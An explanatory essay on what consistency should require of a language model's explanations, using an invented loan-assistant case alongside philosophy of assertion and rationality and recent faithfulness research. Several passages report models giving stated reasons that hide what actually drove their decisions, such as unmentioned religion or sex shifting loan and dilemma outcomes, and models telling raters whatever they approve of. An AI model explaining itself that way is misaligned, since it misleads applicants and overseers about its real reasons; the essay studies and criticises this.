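# What Consistency Across an AI System's Explanations Should Require

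## Explanations, stated reasons and a worked case

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and a growing share of automated decisions, can explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, which researchers call self-explanations. Some systems write the explanation after the answer, while others first write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that leads to the answer. Older methods explain a model from outside, for instance by highlighting the input words that most influenced the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are easier for non-specialists to read, and that this readability creates a strong impression of transparency, whether or not the text describes what happened inside the model.

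People compare the many explanations that a system in daily use produces. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, starts from the way people treat each other's explanations. If Alan explains a choice of food by saying that he prefers sausages to poultry, his listener expects him to choose sausages next time. If he orders chicken instead, his first explanation may have been untrue. But he may also have changed his mind, or the kitchen may have run out of sausages, and in those cases nothing was wrong with his explanation. An AI system that has given many explanations raises the same problem on a larger scale, because some of them will conflict and only some of those conflicts are defects.

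### One applicant, seven steps

In this invented case, a lender uses an assistant built on a language model to decide loan applications and explain each decision on request. In April, the assistant turns down an applicant called Ana.

| Step | What happens | Is it a defect, set beside step 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant declines Ana "because her contract is fixed-term". | (the starting point) |
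| 2 | It approves Ben, whose contract is also fixed-term, "because his savings cover a year of payments". | Does Ana's reason apply to Ben as well? |
| 3 | It has learned nothing new, and says that Ana's contract is permanent. | Can both statements stand? |
| 4 | A document shows that Ana's contract was permanent all along, and the assistant now says so. | Does the correction count against the system? |
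| 5 | Ana's employer makes the contract permanent in May, and the assistant calls it permanent from then on. | Does the statement made in May conflict with the one made in April? |
| 6 | Ana applies to another lender, whose rules ignore contract type. The assistant's explanation leaves the contract out. | Should a reason that counted under one set of rules reappear under another? |
| 7 | A user resubmits Ana's original file and adds an opinion, that her income looks too low. The assistant declines again, now "because her income is too low". | Nothing about Ana has changed. Should the reason have changed? |

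Steps 3 to 7 are separate continuations of step 1 rather than one sequence, since a contract that was permanent all along cannot become permanent in May. Step 3 looks like a clear fault. Steps 2 and 7 are harder to judge, and two people can argue about them without noticing that they disagree about what the assistant committed to when it gave Ana its reason.

### What belongs in a record

A stated reason is what a system says in answer to the question why it gave an answer or took a decision. On its own it is too little to compare with anything. A record adds what a reader needs:

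$$r = (c, i, q, a, s)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $i$ the information available to the system, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer being explained and $s$ the stated reason. In step 1, the context is the first lender's rules in April, and the information is Ana's file, which lists her contract type as "fixed-term". Ana's question is why the assistant declined her application, the answer is the refusal, and the stated reason is that her contract is fixed-term.

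Context matters because two statements that contradict each other in one setting may both be true in different settings. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's input into a fixed context and a part that varies, and defines two explanations as inconsistent when they contradict each other for the same context. In its example, a self-driving car stops. The passenger asks why it stopped and is told that the traffic light is red, then asks why it decided to stop here and is told that the light is green. The two replies would not conflict if they were about different junctions. The context should also include the version of the model. Dix and colleagues distinguish a fixed model from one that new training data has changed, and compare the second to a doctor who changes a treatment after reading a new article in *The Lancet*.

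A good explanation depends on the exact question being asked. Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for ‘Because’*, gives the example of Adam, who is hungry and dislikes pears. He has an apple and a pear before him and eats the apple. "Adam *ate* the apple because he was hungry" seems true, while "Adam ate *the apple* because he was hungry" seems false. With the stress on "ate", the sentence explains why he ate at all. With the stress on "the apple", it should explain why he left the pear, which his hunger doesn't explain. Ana's question has the same ambiguity. The assistant might owe her an account of why it declined her rather than approving her, or of why it declined her rather than passing the file to a human. Good answers to those two questions can cite different facts.

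Each record also documents only a single run. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model, given the same input, can return different answers and explanations on different runs. An auditor who asks about Ana once therefore has only one sample of the system's possible answers and explanations.

### From a stated reason to commitments

"Because her contract is fixed-term" could state more than one kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in the light of which someone acts, and both from reasons that merely explain the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but she is faithful, so it is not a fact and cannot favour killing her. The killing is explained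 by the fact that he believes she is unfaithful. Ana can take the assistant's reason as a justification, meaning that fixed-term contracts count against applicants under the lender's rules, or as an account of what produced the refusal. Whether a language model acts in the light of considerations at all is a separate question, and the loan case does not yet depend on it.

On either reading of the sentence, "because" is factive. In Schnieder's logic, "p because q" implies both p and q. LibreTexts' *Because as a two place operator* offers a test. Nobody can consistently say that George VI became king because Edward VIII abdicated and then add that Edward did not abdicate. So step 1 implies that the assistant declined Ana, that her contract is fixed-term, and that the contract has something to do with the refusal. Anyone with the file can check the first two. The third is much harder to check,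 and most of the trouble over faithfulness comes from it.

These propositions are commitments, meaning that a stated reason asserts them or, together with agreed background knowledge, implies them. For example, a reader needs some knowledge of employment, not just grammar, to see that "fixed-term" and "permanent" exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* calls this kind of inference material rather than formal. It gives the example of inferring "Peter is Greg's cousin" from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son", which depends on what the family words mean.

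Background knowledge can also be wrong. Jang and colleagues took theirs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and used its lists of opposites to find explanations that clash. Some entries treated "man" and "people" as opposites of "person", and the researchers had to remove these by hand after reviewing 3,000 of the conflicts they had detected. An auditor who relies on wrong background knowledge will find contradictions that aren't there, which is why the definition includes the word "agreed".

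Some propositions look like commitments but aren't. Schnieder stresses that true "because" statements are often incomplete. A roof can collapse because a tree fell on it, although a falling tree does not always bring down a roof. Similarly, the meaning of "declined because her contract is fixed-term" does not by itself imply that the assistant declines everyone on a fixed-term contract. Yet people do apply reasons to new cases. Dix and colleagues write $e_X[Y]$ for the explanation of case $X$ read as a rule and applied to case $Y$. Applied to Ben, Ana's explanation gives "decline", but the assistant approved him. Dix and colleagues add that many explanations hold only for cases close to the one that prompted them, so the mismatch may be justified. Whether Ben's savings justify it depends on how generally Ana may interpret the reason she was given.

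"Because" can also introduce evidence rather than an explanation, and an auditor should set this use aside. In "She must like Ann a lot, because she typed Ann's script for her", the second clause gives evidence for the first but does not explain it. Similarly, an assistant that says "the contract must be fixed-term, because the file gives an end date" is reporting how one could tell that the contract is fixed-term.

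We can speak of a system's commitments without claiming that it believes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that people are committed to believing all the consequences of what they believe, although nobody actually believes all of them. The gap between commitment and belief may be wider still for a language model, which may have no beliefs at all, but its text still contains commitments.

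### Consequence and consistency

A statement follows from others if it must be true whenever they are all true. This can hold even if none of them is actually true. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together.

The symbols come from the same logic of belief. For a set of sentences $A$, write $Cn(A)$ for everything that follows from $A$. The operation $Cn$ meets three conditions:

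- **Inclusion:** $A \subseteq Cn(A)$. Every statement follows from itself.
- **Monotony:** if $A \subseteq B$, then $Cn(A) \subseteq Cn(B)$. Extra premises never cancel a conclusion.
- **Iteration:** $Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A))$. Drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing new.

Now let $S_r$ be what the stated reason in record $r$ asserts, and $K$ the agreed background knowledge. The commitments of the record are $Cn(S_r \cup K)$. A set $R$ of records from the same context is consistent when

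$$\bot \notin Cn\Big(K \cup \bigcup_{r \in R} S_r\Big),$$

where $\bot$ stands for any outright contradiction, such as "p and not p". In words: pool everything the stated reasons assert, add the background, and see whether a contradiction follows.

Let $F$ be "Ana's contract is fixed-term" and $P$ be "Ana's contract is permanent". Step 1 asserts $F$ and step 3 asserts $P$. The set $\{F, P\}$ is consistent in pure logic, but no contract is both fixed-term and permanent at once. If $K$ includes that fact, written $\neg(F \wedge P)$, then $F$, $P$ and $K$ together entail $\bot$.

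Because of monotony, adding records never removes a commitment, so a later explanation, however sensible, cannot remove a contradiction between two earlier ones while both still stand. One of the two has to be withdrawn, and belief revision is the theory of how to choose which. Checking records two at a time is also not enough. Suppose the assistant says that everyone it declined in April had a fixed-term contract, that it declined Ana in April, and that her contract was permanent that month. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot.

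### Truth and faithfulness

Explanations can be consistent and still all be false. If a clerk ticked the wrong box in Ana's file, every explanation of her case may repeat "fixed-term" until the document in step 4 turns up.

Faithfulness is the match between a stated reason and what actually produced the answer. It is also distinct from truth. In the case of the clerk's mistake, if the assistant did rely on the entry in the file, its stated reason is faithful even though it is wrong about the contract. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out more generally that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully describe how it got there, or give a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced it.

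Testing whether a stated reason is true differs from testing whether it affects the choice, and Rastogi (2026) did both in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*. Small open models chose between candidates with short profiles and named something they said a rejected candidate's profile lacked, such as a date of death. Truth can be tested by checking the profile, and in a pilot, about 32 percent of the specific complaints named a gap that was not there. To test whether the reason affects the choice, Rastogi took complaints about real gaps, inserted a sentence supplying the missing fact, and asked again. In one design with three models, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect did not reach significance with three other models, or with six candidates instead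 of four. The results therefore support only the limited conclusion that some stated reasons probably affect the choice in some models.

The most important case for an auditor is a set of explanations that is consistent, true in every checkable detail, and unfaithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in loan decisions. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. They looked for features that shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would allow, but that the models cited as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped. In one pair, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, rejected one application because the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern, and approved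 the other because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. The apparent quality of the applicant's English had a similar unmentioned effect on three other models.

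Anyone who sees those two explanations side by side will be suspicious because the applicants' finances match, which rarely happens in an ordinary loan book. There, the assistant could decline only applicants with heavy debts, approve only applicants with good credit, and cite only these facts in its explanations. Every explanation would be true and consistent with the others, even if a sentence about religion settled the close cases. Reading the records would not reveal this, however many there were. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect by changing the inputs. The main weakness of their method is that a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended respect. A quality check rejected 42 percent of the candidate features for reasons of this kind.

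Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, say that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They argue, it seems correctly, that the usual tests of faithfulness only compare a model's outputs with one another, typically before and after a change to the input, and don't examine its internal processes. But by self-consistency they mean agreement between what a model says and how it behaves when someone edits its input, which is different from consistency among its statements. Jang and colleagues observe that a contradictory pair of explanations indicates either a faulty decision process or explanations that misdescribe the process. If the process is at fault, both explanations may be faithful. For example, an assistant that relied on "fixed-term" in one conversation and on "permanent" in the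 next would have to contradict itself to describe its reasoning accurately.

Nobody can simply look up what produced an answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for this reason: researchers rely on indirect measures, these rest on different assumptions, and their verdicts can differ from task to task and model to model. One recent measure asks whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how another model would answer a slightly altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. They scored the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

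$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The score ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This is decent evidence that stated reasons carry information about what a system will do. But in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

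## Why consistency might be required of a language model

In step 3 of the loan case, the assistant contradicts itself about Ana's contract. This is a fault only if some standard of consistency applies to the assistant, and it isn't obvious that one applies to a program trained to predict text. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of not being rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a norm of rationality that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

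If the assistant is like the toaster, Ana needs another basis for her complaint. She could appeal to truth, to the commitments anyone makes by giving a reason, or to how she wants to use the explanation. These grounds depend on different assumptions about the model, and some support stricter requirements than others.

### Truth

Hofweber and colleagues start from belief. What sets belief apart from other ways of representing the world, they argue, is that it has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if it isn't so, while someone who believes it has. They apply this first to a pre-trained model, one that developers have trained only to predict how text continues:

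1. The internal states of such a model do their job if they help to predict the training text.
2. A false representation can do that job too. A simplified and inaccurate picture of the world might even predict the text more efficiently than an accurate one.
3. So truth is not the standard for these states, and they are not beliefs.
4. The training text contradicts itself. A model that has learned it well will reproduce the contradictions, and a demand for consistency would go against what the model is for.

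People are in a different position because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts.

Most models that people talk to have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters favor truthful answers, the argument continues, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. Being true can then become part of those states' function, so they can be beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one fails at its function, and the norm of consistency applies. Hofweber and colleagues allow that developers could also get this result by connecting the model to the world through something like a camera, or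 by training it on text they chose for being true, rather than text that merely happens to be true.

The argument assumes that the internal states represent something and cause the text in the right way. Whether models have beliefs is a larger question, but even if they can, the step from training for truthfulness to a norm of truth is doubtful. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. They compare this to the old puzzle of whether perception connects us to the world or just to appearances. For consistency, the comparison seems too generous. Aiming at truth requires consistency because truths never contradict each other, but answers that people approve of often do. If one rater approves of the claim that fixed-term workers default more often and another approves of its denial, a model that gives each rater the welcome answer does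 everything the ratings reward while contradicting itself.

A defender could reply that a thing's function depends on what its makers intended, not just on what the ratings rewarded. A badly calibrated thermometer is still for measuring temperature. Hofweber and colleagues would probably have some sympathy with this, since they insist that training text be true by design. The norm would then still hold, but it would depend on the developers' purpose and might not apply to a model built mainly to keep people chatting. Where training checks answers against the facts, as it can with a sum or a program that has to run, it is also harder for a wrong answer to win approval.

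A shorter argument for requiring consistent explanations does not depend on the model having beliefs. A lender gives Ana an explanation to tell her something true about her application. Contradictory explanations cannot all be true, so at least one fails to serve that purpose. The argument assumes only that the explanation has a purpose, which is much easier to establish than a fact about the model's internal states.

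The norm that Hofweber and colleagues defend applies to beliefs held at the same time. They don't think that norms for revising beliefs on new evidence apply to present language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for such a model. But a model's beliefs should be consistent with one another after any change, even if an engineer edits the model directly. So the April and May versions of an assistant may disagree with each other, as long as the beliefs within each version are consistent.

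The norm also covers degrees of belief, or credences. To measure a model's credence in a proposition $p$, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it whether $p$ is the case. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability the model gives to replies that amount to "yes", and $ds(p)$ the total for replies that amount to "no". Then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Dividing by the sum leaves out evasive replies. For the sake of accuracy, a model tuned for truthfulness ought to have credences that obey the laws of probability, so that $cr(p) + cr(\neg p) = 1$. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that Ana's contract is fixed-term and 0.5 that it isn't. The Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the contract is fixed-term, the penalty is $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$, and if it isn't, $0.7^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.74$.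 With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalties would be 0.32 and 0.72, so the assistant would do better either way without learning anything about Ana. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the truth is. However, measuring a model's credences from its answers breaks down if the model can lie.

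Consistency across everything a system has ever said is a much stronger demand, and the aim of saying true things doesn't clearly justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses the preface paradox, in which an author stands by each claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistake. The claims and the admission cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable. An assistant with a long record is in the same position. If it has given 1,000 explanations, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 23,000. It should say that some are probably wrong. Doing so doesn't violate the laws of probability, because it can be highly confident in each explanation and also highly confident that at least one is false. Some contradictions are also very hard to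 find, and some philosophers hold that only a recognised inconsistency is irrational. The case for requiring consistency is therefore strong for two statements about one contract but weaker for everything a system has said.

Even a plain contradiction is difficult to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model tuned for truthfulness after training on inconsistent text is subject to two conflicting norms. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational, or it may be accurately reproducing its training text. To tell these apart, they propose training a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they control. In related experiments, the model's internal probabilities tracked the degree of inconsistency in the text. They see this as largely supporting the idea that rational norms affect models, but one would expect the same result from a model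 that had only learned its text well.

### Commitment

A second ground for consistency comes from the philosophy of assertion. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) traces one commitment account to Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone who signs an affidavit is liable to penalties if its contents are false, and Peirce thought that people who make ordinary assertions similarly put their reputations at risk. Robert Brandom's version, which Shapiro prefers, centres on the duty to answer challenges. A speaker whose claim is appropriately challenged must give grounds for it, neutralise the challenge or retract the claim. Hearers may repeat the claim and refer anyone who questions it back to the speaker.

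The assistant's reason has the form of an assertion, and the lender offers it to Ana as one. She may repeat it to a debt adviser on the assistant's authority, so she may also hold somebody responsible for it. Shapiro allows for "Socratic challenges", which show that a speaker's claim is incompatible with something else the speaker has asserted. Ana can make such a challenge in step 3 without knowing what her contract says. The assistant must then either show that the statements are compatible, perhaps because they are about two different jobs, or withdraw one.

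This requirement is more lenient than a ban on contradictions, because a speaker has to respond only when challenged and can do so by withdrawing the claim. But it is stricter about how a speaker drops a claim. An assistant that just starts saying "permanent" has not withdrawn "fixed-term", and Ana can go on citing the earlier claim. Shapiro notes, however, that someone who asserts things lightly and takes them back whenever challenged may lose the authority that made the assertions worth repeating.

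The requirement is weaker for consequences of a speaker's claims that the speaker has not noticed. On Brandom's account, speakers are not entitled to assert anything incompatible with these consequences, but they do not always have to be ready to defend each one.

Commitment in this sense is a status that someone or something holds within a social practice. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, a paper in a York University journal, Muhammad used Brandom's account to test whether a model can hold that status. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then pressed Claude in two ways.

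One prompt told Claude to reconsider using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted the terms but kept its conclusion, reasoning that governments regulate social media and dating apps for similar faults instead of banning them. It didn't explain why such exploitation should still call only for regulation. The other prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that severe and widespread harm would make a ban more defensible. But it never said that its earlier claim was false, and it described what a revision would involve mostly in sentences beginning with "if". Muhammad concludes that Claude did not take responsibility for withdrawing the claim.

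That verdict seems a little harsh. The studies existed only in the prompt, and a careful person who heard about unnamed studies might also answer "if that's right, then…". Muhammad replies that the problem was Claude's ambiguity, not its caution. Claude described how the new evidence would defeat its claim but neither accepted the evidence nor gave up the claim, so nobody could tell where it stood. A fairer test would use something the model has good reason to accept, like the document in step 4. A single conversation with one model is also weak evidence about models in general, as Muhammad largely concedes.

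A more serious difficulty is that someone must be able to make a speaker answer for earlier statements. People often dodge as Claude did, but others can later hold them to their words and treat a correction as binding. Muhammad argues that with a chatbot, the reader supplies most of this continuity. An assistant with no access to Monday's conversation cannot withdraw on Tuesday what it said on Monday. Developers can give it the log, but the lender still has to answer Ana's complaint. Muhammad concludes that responsibility must remain with agents who can undertake commitments. If so, the duty to defend or withdraw the explanation Ana received belongs to the lender, which adopted the assistant's words by sending them to her. That duty is no weaker for belonging to the lender, and it holds whether or not the assistant is arational.

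### Use

People also want explanations so they can predict what a system will do next. Ana, told that her fixed-term contract was the problem, might wait until her employer makes it permanent before applying again. If the next explanation describes the same contract as already permanent, she can't tell whether waiting would help. Hofweber and colleagues call rationality a key part of how people predict each other. We expect others to act on their beliefs and desires, and this works badly for someone whose beliefs contradict each other. Muhammad cites Daniel Dennett's view that treating a system as a believer is often a good way to predict it, but adds that this doesn't settle what the system is committed to.

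The argument needs only two premises, that explanations should help people predict the system and that contradictory explanations support incompatible predictions. Neither premise involves belief or responsibility. A bathroom scale that shows two different weights within a minute isn't irrational, but people can't rely on it to tell them their weight.

Consistency is required to a greater or lesser degree because usefulness comes in degrees. A contradiction about the date on Ana's letter does not harm her if no decision depends on it. Consistency alone is also not enough to make explanations useful. An assistant that tells every applicant "you did not meet our criteria" will never contradict itself, but no one can use its explanations to predict its decisions. Similarly, anyone who reads Ana's reason as a rule will make the wrong prediction for Ben, even though the assistant said nothing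 contradictory about the two of them.

Consistent explanations can be less useful than inconsistent ones. If the assistant actually interprets Ana's file differently from run to run, she would learn from two conflicting explanations that its decisions are unstable, which matching explanations would hide. A developer who trained the explanations to agree without changing the decisions would make the system harder to predict.

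### Whether coherence matters in itself

So far consistency has mattered as a means to something else, but philosophers disagree about whether it also matters in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons such as evidence, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. Its example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. People who disagree about taxes can agree that Ravi's beliefs don't fit together. In the same way, an auditor can see that steps 1 and 3 conflict without opening Ana's file.

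But it is unclear why fit should matter over and above getting each belief right. Way (2022), in a review of the philosopher Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, sets out a form of this doubt that goes back to Niko Kolodny. Reasons are normally things we consider when we make up our minds, yet someone deciding whether to believe that it will rain looks at the forecast and the sky, and doesn't ask whether the belief would make them coherent. Coherence may therefore be just a by-product of following the evidence. Evidence cannot support both "fixed-term" and "permanent" well enough for belief, so an assistant that followed the file would be consistent without aiming to be.

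Worsnip replies that coherence matters earlier, when we set up the options. We treat whether to believe that it will rain and whether to believe that it won't as one question, rather than settling the first and then taking up the second. On Worsnip's view, the incoherence of believing both is a reason to rule out that combination from the start, and we can then think about the evidence alone. This explains why coherence seems to play no part in our thinking even though it has shaped the options we consider.

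Way suspects there is a simpler explanation. Brazil and France can't both win the World Cup, and that fact about football is already a reason not to believe that both will. The same seems true of Ana's contract. No contract is both "fixed-term" and "permanent", so the assistant shouldn't assert both, and it doesn't need a further reason based on coherence.

When two judgement calls are each acceptable on their own, the problem with combining them is harder to explain without appealing to coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a proposition, and so of either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. A credence of 0.61 in the proposition and one of 0.4 in its negation would each be acceptable, but they add up to more than 1. Similarly, a lender might reasonably approve or decline either of two nearly identical borderline applications,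 but still have to explain why it approved one and declined the other.

The doubt may not need a single answer. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, say it is arguably unfair to ask for one reason to be coherent in general, when it would be enough to have some reason in each case where coherence requires something. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) also defends the importance of coherence, but denies that it can be isolated from other things we want, such as responsiveness to evidence. Truth, commitment and use supply reasons for coherence in particular cases. These reasons don't cover every case, but they cover step 3 without assuming that coherence is valuable in itself.

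### What the norm tells a system to give up

A badly stated consistency norm could require the assistant to stick to its mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If coherence gave him a reason to believe whatever follows from his beliefs, he would have a reason to believe that he can fly. Worse, since every proposition follows from itself, any belief would be a reason for itself.

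The usual way to avoid this is to be careful about what the word "required" applies to. Write $A(F)$ for "the assistant stands by its statement that the contract is fixed-term", $A(P)$ for the same with "permanent", and $R(\ldots)$ for "it is required that". A narrow-scope norm puts the earlier statement outside the requirement, while a wide-scope norm puts both statements inside it:

$$\text{narrow: } A(F) \to R(\neg A(P)) \qquad\qquad \text{wide: } R\big(\neg(A(F) \wedge A(P))\big)$$

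Suppose, as in step 4, that a document shows the contract was permanent all along, and that the assistant has not yet withdrawn "fixed-term". The narrow norm and $A(F)$ together imply that the assistant must not say "permanent", even though the document proves it. The wide norm rules out only asserting both, so the assistant can comply by giving up either statement.

Critics object that the wide norm is too even-handed. The assistant would also satisfy it by keeping "fixed-term" and ignoring the document, which is surely the wrong way to become consistent. Defenders answer that a separate norm settles which attitudes may be based on which, so the consistency norm doesn't have to. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, accepts part of each view. On this account, moving from an incoherent state to a coherent one is always structurally rational, and in some cases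 it also matters how one makes the move. The disagreement makes little practical difference for Ana's contract, because the wide norm requires the assistant to give up one of the two statements and the document shows which one.

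## Explanations that contradict each other

Steps 1 and 3 of the loan case contradict each other, because no contract is both fixed-term and permanent. Both statements could still be false, as they would be if Ana were self-employed.

Counting contradictions requires a rule that different graders will apply in the same way. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, has a strict one. The grader must point to two passages that describe the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and at the same time, and that cannot both be true. A passage that the model has withdrawn or offered only as an alternative doesn't count. In one example, a model identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* and then gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer.

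The benchmark applies this rule within a single response, but the rule works just as well for two explanations. In the loan case, it counts step 3 as a contradiction. It excludes step 4, where the assistant corrects itself, and step 5, where the contract has changed. Step 7 isn't a contradiction either, because a fixed-term contract and a low income can both count against the same applicant.

Some explanations contradict each other whatever question the model was answering. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person."

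### Three statements about Ben

Suppose the assistant makes these statements in three different explanations:

1. Everyone on a fixed-term contract lacks a secure income.
2. Ben is on a fixed-term contract.
3. Ben's income is secure.

Write $F(x)$ for "$x$ is on a fixed-term contract", $S(x)$ for "$x$ has a secure income" and $b$ for Ben. The statements are then

$$\forall x\,(F(x) \to \neg S(x)), \qquad F(b), \qquad S(b).$$

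Any two of the three statements can be true together. Statements 1 and 2 can both be true if Ben's income is not secure, 1 and 3 if his contract is permanent, and 2 and 3 if the generalisation is false. But the three cannot all be true, because 1 and 2 together imply that Ben's income is not secure, which contradicts 3.

Some conflicts appear only when three or more statements are considered together, and the number of groups to check grows quickly. A set of 200 statements contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) lists the usual methods, most of which compare pairs. One alternative is to give a language model the whole set and ask whether all the statements can be true together. This takes a single query but relies on the model to detect the conflict.

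A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, is more dependable once somebody has translated the statements into formulas. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used solvers to test whole sets of answers. They wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access control, each with several linked questions. For every question, a model had to classify a statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it or left open. A set of answers passed if the model's commitments could all be true together with the file's facts and rules. An answer of "unknown" added no commitment.

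Five open-weight models, answering without a chain of thought, got 74 to 80 percent of the individual answers right, but only 46 to 56 percent of their sets were consistent. These figures are slightly uncertain, since DeepSeek-R1's score is 56 percent in one of the paper's tables and 62 percent in another. The gap between single answers and sets is expected, because one wrong answer can make a whole set inconsistent.

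Wrong answers can also agree with each other. The case files are consistent, so a set with no wrong answers must be consistent. If DeepSeek-R1 got 80 percent of its answers right and its mistakes were independent, it would get all the answers in a set of five right only about a third of the time. Yet 56 percent of its sets were consistent. Unless its mistakes cluster heavily in the hardest files, a fair number of those sets contained a mistake. When Salla and colleagues sent the conflicting answers back to the models for repair, 88 to 94 percent of the sets became consistent, but 15 to 21 percent of the individual answers were still wrong.

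### Generalisations with exceptions

People often state generalisations more strongly than they mean them. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", and then says penguins can't. Taken literally, the explanation contradicts the second answer. If a person said both things, most listeners would assume that the speaker knew about penguins and meant "all birds" loosely. Philosophers call this charity.

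How charitably readers interpret statements affects how many contradictions they find. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) follows a common definition in language research, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. This is looser than requiring that they cannot both be true, so "Cassie hates coffee" may contradict "She buys coffee everyday", even though Cassie might be buying it for her colleagues.

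Chan and colleagues took 275 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, for which "contradiction" was the most common label. They chose these pairs because people disagree about them. The labellers weren't unanimous on any pair, and on average only 62 of the 100 saw a contradiction. In one pair, the first sentence says that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the second says that "they" couldn't disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called this a contradiction, but the sentences could both be true if the organisers had fixed the dates and promised to keep them quiet. An error rate based on these labels would include many pairs that a good number of readers find compatible.

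The researchers then asked 13 models to write explanations that would reconcile the pairs, and used another language model as judge. An explanation succeeded if it was compatible with the first sentence and, together with it, made the second one likely, which is harder than showing that both could be true. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding on 63 percent of the 195 pairs that the judge had first called contradictory.

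This skill should make an auditor cautious, because a model that can invent a coffee run for Cassie can also invent an exception for Ben. Such a story shows that two statements could both be true, but gives no evidence that the system was taking the exception into account when it made the first one.

A reasonable test of an exception is whether a competent speaker would have accepted it before the conflict came up. Penguins pass this test as an exception to "birds fly", but an example from Mayne and colleagues fails it. They gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. The principle fits both choices only with an exception for cases where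 doing nothing would kill women. Few people who read the first explanation would guess that exception, and the model would probably not have volunteered it.

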